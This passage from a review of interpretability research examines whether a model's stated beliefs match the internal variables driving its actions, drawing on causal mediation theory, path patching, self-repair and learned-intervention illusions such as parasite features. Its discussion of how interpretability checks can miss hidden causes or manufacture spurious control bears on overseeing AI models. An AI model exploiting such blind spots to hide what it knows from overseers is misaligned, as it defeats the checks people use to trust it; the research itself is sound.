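Steele and colleagues found the subspace that controlled the recipient at the colour word, which rules out the explanation that a swap there cannot affect the recipient. They suggest that the model reads the colour through different features when it reports the colour and when it applies the rule. If so, a model's report of a fact does not reliably show which value its inferences use.

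The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where intervening on the colour subspace often changed the recipient too, and intervening on the recipient subspace changed the reported colour in 29% of cases. The two subspaces were still nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.17 (0.11 in Qwen), so nearly perpendicular subspaces can have overlapping effects. Pythia-2.8B could not apply the rule, so the separation could not be tested in that model.

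Each figure comes from 240 new items, but only one training run of the subspace and one sorting rule. Steele and colleagues say other rules are needed to show the result isn't an artefact of the template. Their earlier hand-built interventions failed because the prompt repeated the colour near the question, so the model could copy it from there instead of using the altered value.

### Acting against information the model has

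The gap can extend to a model's actions. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a 9-by-9 grid where it has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt shows the whole grid at every step. Before the model began to reason, probes on its activations always correctly identified whether it held the key and whether the door was open, even in states left out of the probes' training. The probes also located the model to within one square 96% of the time. Yet in three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The separate question may have drawn out information that the model did not use when it chose the move.

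Okcu and colleagues measured the mismatch across 3,194 moves. They combined the probes' outputs into a probability q(s) for each possible state s, and estimated from the model's own choices how much it values each state, g(s). If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, the belief-action gap for a chosen action a is

R = max over a′ of E_q[g(T(s, a′))] − E_q[g(T(s, a))],

where E_q is the average under q. This is the value the model gives up by not taking the action that looks best on its decoded beliefs.

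The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, although the probes became less certain about the state. But these averages rely heavily on g, which is a poor model of the agent's choices. It predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A control in a separate grid of four rooms is a better sign that the activations contained useful information. When Okcu and colleagues trained the value model on a planner's best moves instead of the agent's own, its accuracy rose from 45% to 96%.

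Replacing the agent's reasoning with text from a decision that ended in a different move usually made the agent prefer that move. The replacement move got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the original move. Changing activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning had much less effect. Pushing the activations towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Swapping a small subspace never produced the intended action, and copying the entire activations from another run did so in 21% of cases.

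Okcu and colleagues chose the edited tokens because they could read from them how decided the model was, so the edits did not test the variables for the key, the door or the location. They do not conclude that the model ignores its information about the state. The reasoning was also typically about 1,500 tokens long, so the model could still have read its original choice from the text before the edited tokens. A direct test would copy the variable for holding the key into a run where the agent has no key, and check whether the agent heads for the door.

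More capable models can also fail to turn correct beliefs into good decisions. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to schedule meetings among people who did not all know about the latest changes to one another's calendars. On matched cases, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out everyone's beliefs correctly but found the best plan given those beliefs only 68% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the best plan every time. Supplying the correct beliefs raised Claude's score on a slightly different set of cases from 69% to at most 81%. Much of Claude's shortfall must therefore come from planning, so a bad decision is weak evidence that a model ignored something it knew.

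### Heads that favour the fact or the belief

The experiments in *Mechanist*, which an AI research system of the same name designed and ran, come closer to comparing a fact with someone's opinion of it. Each prompt states a false belief, such as James's belief that a final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey, and then asks about either the belief or reality. The system scored a model by which of the two answers the model gave a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

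In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on questions about the belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about reality stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief to 100%. Switching off random heads changed little, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

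Scores of 34% and 21% are well below chance, so the model mostly switched to the other answer rather than just becoming confused. The heads probably don't store where the final is, because the system accepted a set of heads only if the model's score on plain factual questions dropped by at most ten points without them. They seem to influence whether the model answers from the fact or the stated belief, which is roughly what the router does in the colour experiments.

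This division may not hold in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, the system needed 25 heads to affect answers about reality, although a single head still mattered most for answers about belief. Amplifying the relevant heads also improved answers less in larger models. The gain was 15 percentage points in Pythia-410M and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B.

### One swap, two forecasts

None of these experiments measures both a physical prediction and an observer's report after the same swap. Liu and Chen's model predicts only what the balls do. Steele and colleagues measure two outputs, but both are answers about a colour given in the prompt. *Mechanist* compares two answers about a sentence.

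An extension of the two-ball arena could provide the missing comparison. Suppose a screen hides part of the arena, and an observer says at every step where a ball is. While the ball is behind the screen, the observer assumes it keeps the speed and direction it had when it disappeared. A model would learn to predict both the ball's position and the observer's statement. Collisions behind the screen would make the two diverge, because they change the ball's path without the observer seeing it.

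The researcher would then change a candidate variable while the ball is hidden. Three kinds of variable would have different effects:

| Candidate variable | Forecast position | Forecast statement while the ball is hidden | Forecast statement once it reappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ball's velocity | changes | stays the same | changes |
| the observer's estimate of the velocity | stays the same | changes | stays the same |
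| one variable that serves as both | changes | changes | changes |

The timing of the effects helps distinguish these two variables. Changing the ball's real velocity should not affect the observer's statement until the ball comes out in an unexpected place, while changing the observer's estimate should affect the statement immediately and stop mattering once the observer can see the ball again.

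The test would work only if the model forecast both outputs well, including after hidden collisions, which is a demanding condition. In a simulated household that Yin and colleagues used, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 96% of questions about the state of the scene but only 63% of questions about what each agent believed. With so many errors, a swap that failed to change a belief would be hard to interpret.

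The researcher would also have to learn the candidate's directions separately for each step, since they change as the model runs. They would then have to measure how the usual controls (no change, a random change of equal size, and a change to the wrong ball) affect both forecasts. Otherwise, a change that disrupted the model's state could alter both the path and the statement, and be mistaken for a change to a variable that controls both.

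## What follows when one variable controls both predictions, or neither?

Suppose a researcher copies a candidate variable into a run of the vault's predictor, and both the forecast scale reading and the forecast of the guard's words change, while random changes of the same size affect neither. This result doesn't show that the predictor has a single variable for what is there and what people think is there. At least four internal structures would produce it, and in three of them the predictor distinguishes the two.

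### Four structures behind joint control

In a chain, the diamond variable D controls the predicted scale reading directly, and it controls the prediction of the guard's words through V, the variable for what the camera shows.

A merged variable, M, feeds both predictions directly, because the predictor never learned the difference.

In a bundle, the predictor has separate variables D and V, but the subspace the researcher copies contains both. Training a subspace on clear-camera runs can easily produce a bundle, because D and V agree in those runs and including the extra variable doesn't raise the loss.

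In a shared store, the predictor keeps two records in the same format, one of the fact and one of the guard's view, and a selector elsewhere picks the one needed to answer the question. Steele and colleagues found a value slot and router for colours that work roughly like this. A swap that overwrites both records changes both predictions.

Two swaps involving fake images distinguish most of these structures. In test A, the base run has the diamond behind a fake image, and the source run has a plainly empty pedestal. In test B, the base run has the diamond in plain view, and the source run has a theft hidden by a fake image.

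| Structure | What the swap copies | Test A changes | Test B changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| chain | D | scale only | both |
| merged variable | M | both | both or neither |
| bundle | D and V | both | scale only |
| shared store | both records | both | scale only |

Test A alone can't distinguish a bundle from a merged variable. Its source run has a missing diamond and an empty picture, so copying D and V together has the same effect as copying M. Test B can distinguish them because its source run has D = 0 but V = 1. A merged variable has only one value to copy from that run, which is 1 if the fake fooled the predictor and 0 if it didn't. In either case, both predictions change or neither does.

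A researcher can partly check for merging without a swap. If M alone determines both predictions, the predictor can never forecast both an empty scale and a satisfied guard, so one such forecast shows that the merger is incomplete. Wrong forecasts are weaker evidence of merging, because a predictor with separate variables may have failed to infer that the diamond was gone. Test A still works on such a predictor, since neither run in the test contains a hidden theft.

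A researcher can distinguish a bundle from a shared store by narrowing the subspace. In a bundle, D and V occupy different directions, so the researcher can search the copied subspace for a smaller part that changes only the scale reading in test A. In a shared store, both records use the same directions, so no smaller subspace will change only that reading when copied at every location. The researcher can still change that reading alone by overwriting only the record of the fact, at its own location. A failed search proves little, because it may have missed a direction or the variable may not occupy a flat subspace.

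The researcher can find the selector by swapping at the query position, the point just before the answer. Suppose the predictor answers yes or no to whether the scale will show the diamond's weight and whether the guard will say the diamond is there. In the base run, the question is about the scale after a hidden theft, and the answer is no. In the source run, the question is about the guard after a theft in plain view, and the answer is also no. If the swap copies the answer, the patched run's answer will still be no. If it copies the selection of which record to read, the answer will be yes, because it will come from the guard's view of the base scene. A yes rules out a fully merged variable but not a bundle, because a model with D and V in different directions also has to select which one to read.

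### Holding the intermediate variable fixed

To test for a chain, the researcher can swap D in a clear-camera run while holding V at its base value. If D affects the guard's forecast statement only through V, the statement stays at "It's there" while the scale reading drops to zero. If the statement changes, D must also affect it by another route.

This shows the route but not what V represents, because even a merged predictor will have some late variable that affects only the guard's words, and holding that variable fixed would also keep the statement from changing. A fake image can be used to distinguish V from such a variable, since swapping D behind the fake leaves V at 1, whereas a late copy of M changes whenever M does.

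The standard definitions of effects along different routes come from Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Let X be the variable that the experimenter changes from x₀ to x₁, W an intermediate variable, and Y the outcome. Write W(x) and Y(x) for the values that follow when X is x, and Y(x, w) for the outcome when the experimenter sets both X and W. Then

total effect = Y(x₁) − Y(x₀)

controlled direct effect at w = Y(x₁, w) − Y(x₀, w)

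natural direct effect = Y(x₁, W(x₀)) − Y(x₀)

natural indirect effect = Y(x₀, W(x₁)) − Y(x₀).

The controlled direct effect fixes W at a value the experimenter chooses, while the natural effects use the value W would have had anyway. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works for this patient only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the treatment. The controlled direct effect is not zero when aspirin is supplied.

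In the vault, let X be D, changing from 1 to 0, and let W be V.

| Prediction | Camera | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scale reading | clear or fake | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| guard's words | clear | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| guard's words | fake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A path-specific effect generalises these to any set of paths. The researcher picks some arrows in the causal diagram, holds every other arrow at its value from the unaltered run, and measures the total effect in the resulting model. For the path D → V → R, this effect is −1 with a clear camera and 0 with a fake image.

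So far each prediction depends on D by only one route. Now give the guard a floor alarm that rings when nothing rests on the pedestal, so that the guard says "It's there" only if the camera shows a diamond and the alarm is silent. The rule becomes R = V and D. With a clear camera, the effects on the guard's words are:

| Change | Total effect | Through the camera only | Through the alarm only |
|---|---|---|---|
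| diamond removed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| diamond returned | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Either sign of trouble convinces the guard that the diamond is gone, so each route alone accounts for the whole effect of removing it. Both signs must clear to convince the guard that the diamond is back, so neither route alone accounts for any of the effect of returning it. Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, which here gives −1 = −1 − 0. The direct and indirect effects of the same change add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general.

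### The recanting witness

Suppose the researcher can't set D directly and can only change an earlier cause, such as whether a thief takes the diamond. To measure how much the theft affects the guard's words through the camera alone, the camera would have to receive D = 0, as if the theft had happened, while the alarm received D = 1, as if it had not. No single experiment can do this, because D can't have both values at once.

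Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a recanting witness because it seems to act differently on each path, like a witness who changes their story. It lies on the path of interest and also has another path to the outcome that the researcher wants to exclude. They prove that when such a variable exists, the effect along the path of interest is not identifiable, meaning that two causal models can agree on all the data and still give different values for that effect.

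Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. A researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. This question can't be answered because pneumonia is a recanting witness, meaning that it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

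The result is stronger than the familiar warning about correlation and causation, because it holds even with a complete set of controlled experiments. The proof uses two models of how a treatment changes a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a patient has a symptom. Each model has three equally common types of patient.

| Patient type | Model 1: symptom untreated → treated | Model 2: symptom untreated → treated |
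|---|---|---|
| 1 | no → yes | yes → yes |
| 2 | yes → no | yes → no |
| 3 | yes → no | no → no |

In both models, two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients have the symptom, so every trial gives the same result under either model. But the treatment changes whether a patient has the symptom in every patient in model 1, and in only a third of patients in model 2. The path-specific effect depends on which model is right, and to find out, a doctor would have to both treat and not treat the same patient.

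Avin and colleagues note that the effect can still be identifiable in linear models. They also prove that experiments are enough to identify it when there is no recanting witness and no hidden cause affects two of the variables. An experimenter who sets D directly can test the camera and the alarm under separate settings, so D isn't a recanting witness. Medical researchers rarely have such control, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still needs stronger assumptions for the affected paths.

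### What changes when the experimenter can rerun the model

A neural network is like a patient whom the doctor can both treat and not treat. The researcher can run the same scene with and without the theft, record D each time, and send one value to the camera and the other to the alarm. This technique is called path patching. For the camera path, it takes three runs:

1. Run the scene without the theft and note the forecast.
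2. Run it with the theft and record V.
3. Run it without the theft again, but overwrite V with the recorded value.

For the alarm path, the researcher runs the scene with the theft but restores V to its value from the run without the theft. Geiger and colleagues describe path patching as recursive interchange interventions, in which an already patched run can supply the values for the next swap.

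Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths by giving each user of a shared value its own copy. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input. With a separate copy of the input x for each path, the output is

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Changing only x₃ tests the path that runs through both layers. The result is Pearl's path-specific effect for a network without randomness. With L such layers there are 2^L paths, so researchers have to test them in groups.

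Even in a tiny model, a plausible list of paths can leave out a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how a two-layer transformer repeats earlier text, for example by completing a second "N" as "Nathan" when that name has already appeared. The standard explanation uses a few paths through certain attention heads. It scored 28% on a scale where 0% is as bad as treating the key heads as irrelevant and 100% matches the full model on every example. Adding paths in which other first-layer heads relay information about the same tokens raised the score to 49%.

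A researcher who can rerun the network can compute the effect of every path, but must still adopt a convention for which run provides the background. The researcher can start from a run with the diamond and remove the information that flows through V, which interpretability researchers call noising, or start from a run without the diamond and restore that information, which they call denoising. With the alarm installed, noising changes the guard's words and denoising does not.

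Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between the two is an interaction term. If a and a′ are the two inputs and C is the patched component, the interaction is

Y(a) − Y(a′, C(a)) − Y(a, C(a′)) + Y(a′).

In the alarm example it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the entire effect is interaction. (They call the noising result the natural indirect effect and the denoising result the pure indirect effect. Pearl's natural indirect effect, with a′ as the starting point, is the pure one.)

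They point out that every component in a transformer has a bypass, because each layer adds its output to a stream that continues past it. A component's measured effect can therefore depend on what the rest of the stream carries. They compared how the two methods rank GPT-2 small's attention heads at completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. The rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the second prompt only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15.

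Closely matched prompts keep the interaction small, but they can also hide part of the mechanism. Four heads that help detect the repeated name ranked in the top 26 under noising with the three-name prompts, but not when the names were only swapped. The choice of test network also matters. The interaction was practically zero in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from hand-written programs, so a method that does well on such networks may do worse on trained ones.

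Noising shows whether a route is necessary for the prediction when everything else is in place, and denoising shows whether the route is sufficient when nothing else is. Neither method gives the one true effect of the route. For the vault, a researcher should run and report both tests, because a route that passes only one is still part of the mechanism.

### When a swap changes neither prediction

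The same asymmetry can make a real cause look irrelevant. Suppose the predictor stores whether the diamond is present in two copies, D₁ and D₂, and forecasts the diamond's weight if either copy is 1 (S = D₁ or D₂). Each cell of the table gives the forecast after copying values from a run where the diamond's presence is reversed.

| Base run | No swap | Swap D₁ | Swap D₂ | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
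| diamond present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| diamond gone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who only removed the diamond, one copy at a time, would conclude that neither copy matters. Inserting each copy separately into runs without a diamond reveals that both do. If the rule were "D₁ and D₂", removing one copy at a time would reveal that both matter, while inserting one at a time would reveal neither.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the same small network to show the limits of another common test. The test keeps one part of a network, deletes the rest, and checks whether the outputs stay the same. Either copy passes on its own, and preferring the smallest explanation leaves them tied. Intervening on single components in the full network breaks the tie. When the diamond is present, forcing D₁ to 0 leaves the full network's forecast at 1 but would change the forecast of a network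 that had only D₁.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research systematically misses such causes because it relies on asking whether the output would differ without a given component. In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, they call it preemption.

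Preemption and simultaneous causes call for different remedies. In preemption, the researcher can remove the active cause and look for what takes over. The researcher can also hold some other variables at the values they actually had, then remove the suspected cause. This option comes from Joseph Halpern's definition of causation, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts. If the backup stays inactive, as it was in the original run, removing the main component will change the output. Holding variables fixed doesn't help with D₁ and D₂, because keeping D₂ at its actual value of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged when D₁ is removed. For simultaneous causes, Mueller recommends inserting values as well as removing them, using more varied inputs, and where possible intervening on several components at once.

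Mueller also warns that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling down the mountain, and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. The same pattern occurs in the vault if thieves always hang a fake image when they steal. The theft leads to the fake image, and the fake image keeps the guard saying "It's there", but the guard would have said so without any theft. Swapping a variable that represents the theft therefore leaves the predicted report unchanged, even though the predictor uses that variable to predict what the camera will show. To detect the variable's role, the researcher has to measure intermediate variables such as T as well as the final predictions.

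### Components that compensate for damage

Something like preemption occurs in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, a later layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for backups to develop. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect across ordinary text and for single attention heads, though it was noisy and partial.

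The term "self-repair" suggests a mechanism that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of it is already there in the undamaged model. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. They then moved those neurons gradually from their value on a statement (λ = 1) to their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much each of various later directions, r, contributed to the right answer. The contribution roughly followed a straight line,

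E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is the direction's contribution at the midpoint and γ_r is its slope. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight. It offsets part of the main neurons' signal in the undamaged model, and weakening that signal weakens the offset, which looks like repair.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at settings in between fairly well, which is evidence against a switch that turns on at some threshold. But Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, and they tested one task at one position in the text, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different elsewhere.

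In GPT-2's name task, the heads that researchers call backups don't all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each one contributed to the gap between the right and wrong names, before and after they removed the main group of heads that copy the name. One head's contribution grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another's rose from -0.36 to 0.24. Three others contributed about the same before and after. Removing all 144 heads in the model reduced the gap by 3.7, less than the 4.8 from removing only the 26 in the known circuit. The remaining heads, which help when the circuit is working, push towards the wrong name once it is removed.

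In the vault, a swap of D therefore measures the net effect after any later components have compensated. If the forecast of the scale barely changes, the researcher can measure the direct effect by repeating the swap while holding the component suspected of compensating at its base value. The result also depends on the replacement value. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, setting a neuron to zero moves it by a different amount for every input, whereas copying its value from a matched run always moves it from 1 to −1.

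### How often do models hide their causes?

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have similar effects, those effects often add up, in which case removing any one component makes a measurable difference.

One name-copying head in GPT-2 small is nearly a counterexample. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring this head alone raised the gap between the names by 2.6, more than restoring any other head, but removing it alone lowered the gap by only 0.3. It would rank twelfth in a search based on removal. But heads that respond only after the removal could produce the same figures, so this may be preemption rather than overdetermination.

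*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical way to address missed causes. It sorts connections by whether their effects combine as an "and", an "or" or a sum. Noising finds every part of an "and" but not of an "or", denoising does the reverse, and both find sums. Comparing the results of the two searches therefore separates the three types without testing every combination. The searches must be equally sensitive, because otherwise the method can mistake a sum for an "and" or an "or". In the paper's experiments, "or" connections typically linked backup routes for one function, and "and" connections joined different functions that the task required.

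*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that overdetermination complicates interventions but doesn't rule them out in principle. That seems right for networks, where researchers can intervene on any combination of components, but the computation required is a serious obstacle. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets.

If a group of neurons is small enough, every subset can be tested. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying all 12 neurons' values from the question about the first step usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where this happened, copying either of two subsets with no neurons in common had the same effect.

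So a set of neurons that controls an answer need not be the only one. Mueller describes a slightly different problem, because here swapping either subset would have revealed its effect. Separate subsets were also more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when the preference was stronger), and a slight preference is easier to overturn. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so that comparison is only suggestive.

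A null result can also be correct when another test seems to contradict it. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Each neuron's activation was nearly the same on every question. The model needed that constant signal to answer well, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about the particular city.

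## Can a learned intervention create control that the model does not have?

A swap can also mislead by changing a prediction that does not ordinarily depend on the variable. This is mainly a risk when a search chooses what to swap. To change an output, a swap must pick up some difference between the base and source runs and move the activation in a way that affects later layers. If distributed alignment search (DAS) has found a real variable, the same direction does both. But the search may also combine two unrelated directions, one that only reflects the difference and one that changes the output. In the vault, it could combine the direction for the diamond with the direction that controls the guard's words. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the predictor derives those words from the diamond.

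### A path the network never uses

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the problem using two kinds of direction. A disconnected direction has different values in the two runs, but swapping them doesn't affect the output because later layers don't respond to changes along it. A dormant direction could affect the output, but it has nearly the same value in both runs, so a swap has almost no effect.

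A mixture of the two can change the output. Let u be a disconnected direction and v a dormant one, perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. A swap along (u + v)/√2 changes the activation by

½ (u·(h_s − h_b)) (u + v).

The two runs differ only along u, but the swap also moves the activation along v, and that movement changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is 0, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries x to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, a successful swap makes the network output 5.

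| Direction of the swap | Patched hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| mixture, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both swaps score perfectly. But the mixture leaves the third unit alone and works by switching on a unit that no input ever activates.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern in the task where GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to" with the right name. They used DAS to find a direction for whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched the feed-forward network in layer 8, which processes each token separately and which earlier research had found contributes little to the task. They also searched the stream after layer 8, the running total to which every layer adds its update.

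The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| What the swap copies | Feed-forward network | Stream |
|---|---|---|
| learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward network's final weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. Without its disconnected part, the learned direction there lost most of its effect. Copying the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the stream, all three swaps had similar effects. (No part of the stream is disconnected from everything later, so for that column the team removed the part that three name-copying heads don't read.)

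The team found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random ones, which suggests that such effects depend little on what the network has learned. They also found the pattern in factual recall, where a learned direction can change a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They expect it in any feed-forward network that lies between two parts of a model that pass information through the stream. The pattern would also explain why developers can sometimes edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that does not seem to store it.

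### A test that rejects the real path

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They point out that earlier layers determine how activations vary from input to input, and that this variation can lie partly along directions that later layers do not use. A genuine variable can therefore have a disconnected part too, and removing that part can weaken it.

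The toy network's third unit, which carries the number, is an example. Its direction splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change. The test that exposed the direction in GPT-2 would therefore reject this unit, even though the network relies on it.

The third unit's remainder keeps only 20% of the effect if it is left at its reduced length. If it is scaled back to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, the output is 5 again. The test fails either way, because the mixture's remainder keeps at least as much of the effect as the third unit's, 40% at the reduced length and 100% at full length. Only one dimension of this hidden layer affects the output, so after rescaling, every remainder points in the same direction.

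The test can use more dimensions in GPT-2, where 768 reach the output. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remainder, so a shorter vector can't explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the GPT-2 result would mislead anyone. The learned direction in the feed-forward network made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of pairs, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They had seen accuracies of around 85% in a study of another model. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three components with an effect of this size would reliably change the answer. That is a reasonable defence of their measure, but few researchers would claim to have found a variable based on a 4.2% success rate. The example therefore shows that the mechanism exists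 more clearly than it shows a danger in practice.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) provides examples with much higher scores. It drops the requirement that one direction be disconnected and the other dormant. Both directions can be active during the model's normal operation, as long as the model does not use one to compute the other.

A discriminative direction p separates inputs by some feature. For an activation h and a threshold α, p·h is above α when the feature is present and below −α when it is absent. A steering direction q controls the model's answer. For a threshold β, the model gives one answer when q·h is above β and the other when q·h is below −β. A parasite feature is a candidate variable that uses differences along p to move the activation along q, although p and q operate independently in the model.

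Suppose we add one neuron to a language model. The neuron registers whether a sentence's subject is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A swap along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction for singular and plural verbs can nevertheless make the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural.

Their main theorem concerns invertible linear maps, which are more flexible than the rotations in standard DAS. With a rotation, a swap reads the difference between the runs along some direction and writes it back along the same one. With a general linear map, it can read along one direction and write along another, and it can amplify what it writes. If p and q are perpendicular, the swap in the proof is

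h′ = h_b + (p·(h_s − h_b)) (p + λq),

where λ is the amplification. It has to be large enough to change the answer when the two inputs differ in the feature, and small enough to leave the answer alone when they don't. Three measurements of the activations determine whether such a value exists:

- the largest size of q·h for any input, called max;
- the smallest distance between any input's |q·h| and β, called gap;
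- the largest difference in p·h between two inputs that share the feature, called spread.

When the inputs differ in the feature, p·h differs by more than 2α, so the swap moves the activation along q by more than 2αλ. That has to be at least max + β to carry even the furthest activation across both thresholds. When the inputs share the feature, the swap moves the activation by at most λ × spread, which has to stay below gap. A suitable λ exists if

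gap / spread > (max + β) / (2α).

The theorem shows that under this condition, some linear map makes the network pass as an implementation of "if the feature is present, give this answer". This holds even if p and q are perpendicular and concern unrelated things. A slight limitation is that the match is complete only if the network's ordinary answers already agree with the algorithm, because in the proof, swaps between inputs that share the feature leave the answer unchanged.

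A second theorem covers rotations. A rotation cannot amplify a feature, so it can create control that the model does not have only if the feature is already strong (α > max + β) and activations that share the feature vary little. Standard DAS learns a rotation, so it is less likely to create such control, but it still can.

### Verbs that agree with gender

Sutter and colleagues invented a rule that English doesn't have to find a parasite feature in a trained model. Under this rule, the verb should be "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". Pythia-1B, an open model from 2023, does not follow this rule, so no variable inside it should make the verb's number depend on the subject's gender.

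They searched with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation, applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of them. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs, where it gave gender strong control over the verb in many layers. Ordinary rotations had a weaker effect.

Results in two other models suggest that ordinary rotations can also be misleading. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17, and a rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT-2 medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12. For comparison, the flexible map multiplied the odds by about 74 in Pythia-1B when the team trained it on real agreement, in which a plural subject takes a plural verb.

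The real and invented variables had different geometry. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had learned and recorded how the output changed. For real agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also separated the outputs, but for the invented rule the two directions were perpendicular. All the unaltered sentences lay in a region where the verb stayed singular, and only the intervention moved them out of it.

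### A carry that can add seven

That parasite feature is harmless because nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender. The variable for carrying a one in two-digit addition is more serious because the benchmark *MIB* includes it as a plausible part of how a model adds. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, so copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Standard DAS reached only 65% on this variable in Llama-3.1 8B.

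With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues controlled the carry almost perfectly in layer 20. But they could also train the map so that the same feature changed the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. The same method would therefore support a carry that adds seven, so that removing it turns 91 into 84. Its success with the real carry doesn't show that it discovered a variable that rotations had missed.

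They also deleted the two-dimensional subspace and let the model add as usual:

| What the team deleted | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| nothing | 99.1% |
| the learned subspace | 98.8% |
| random subspaces of the same size | 99.12% on average (± 0.13) |

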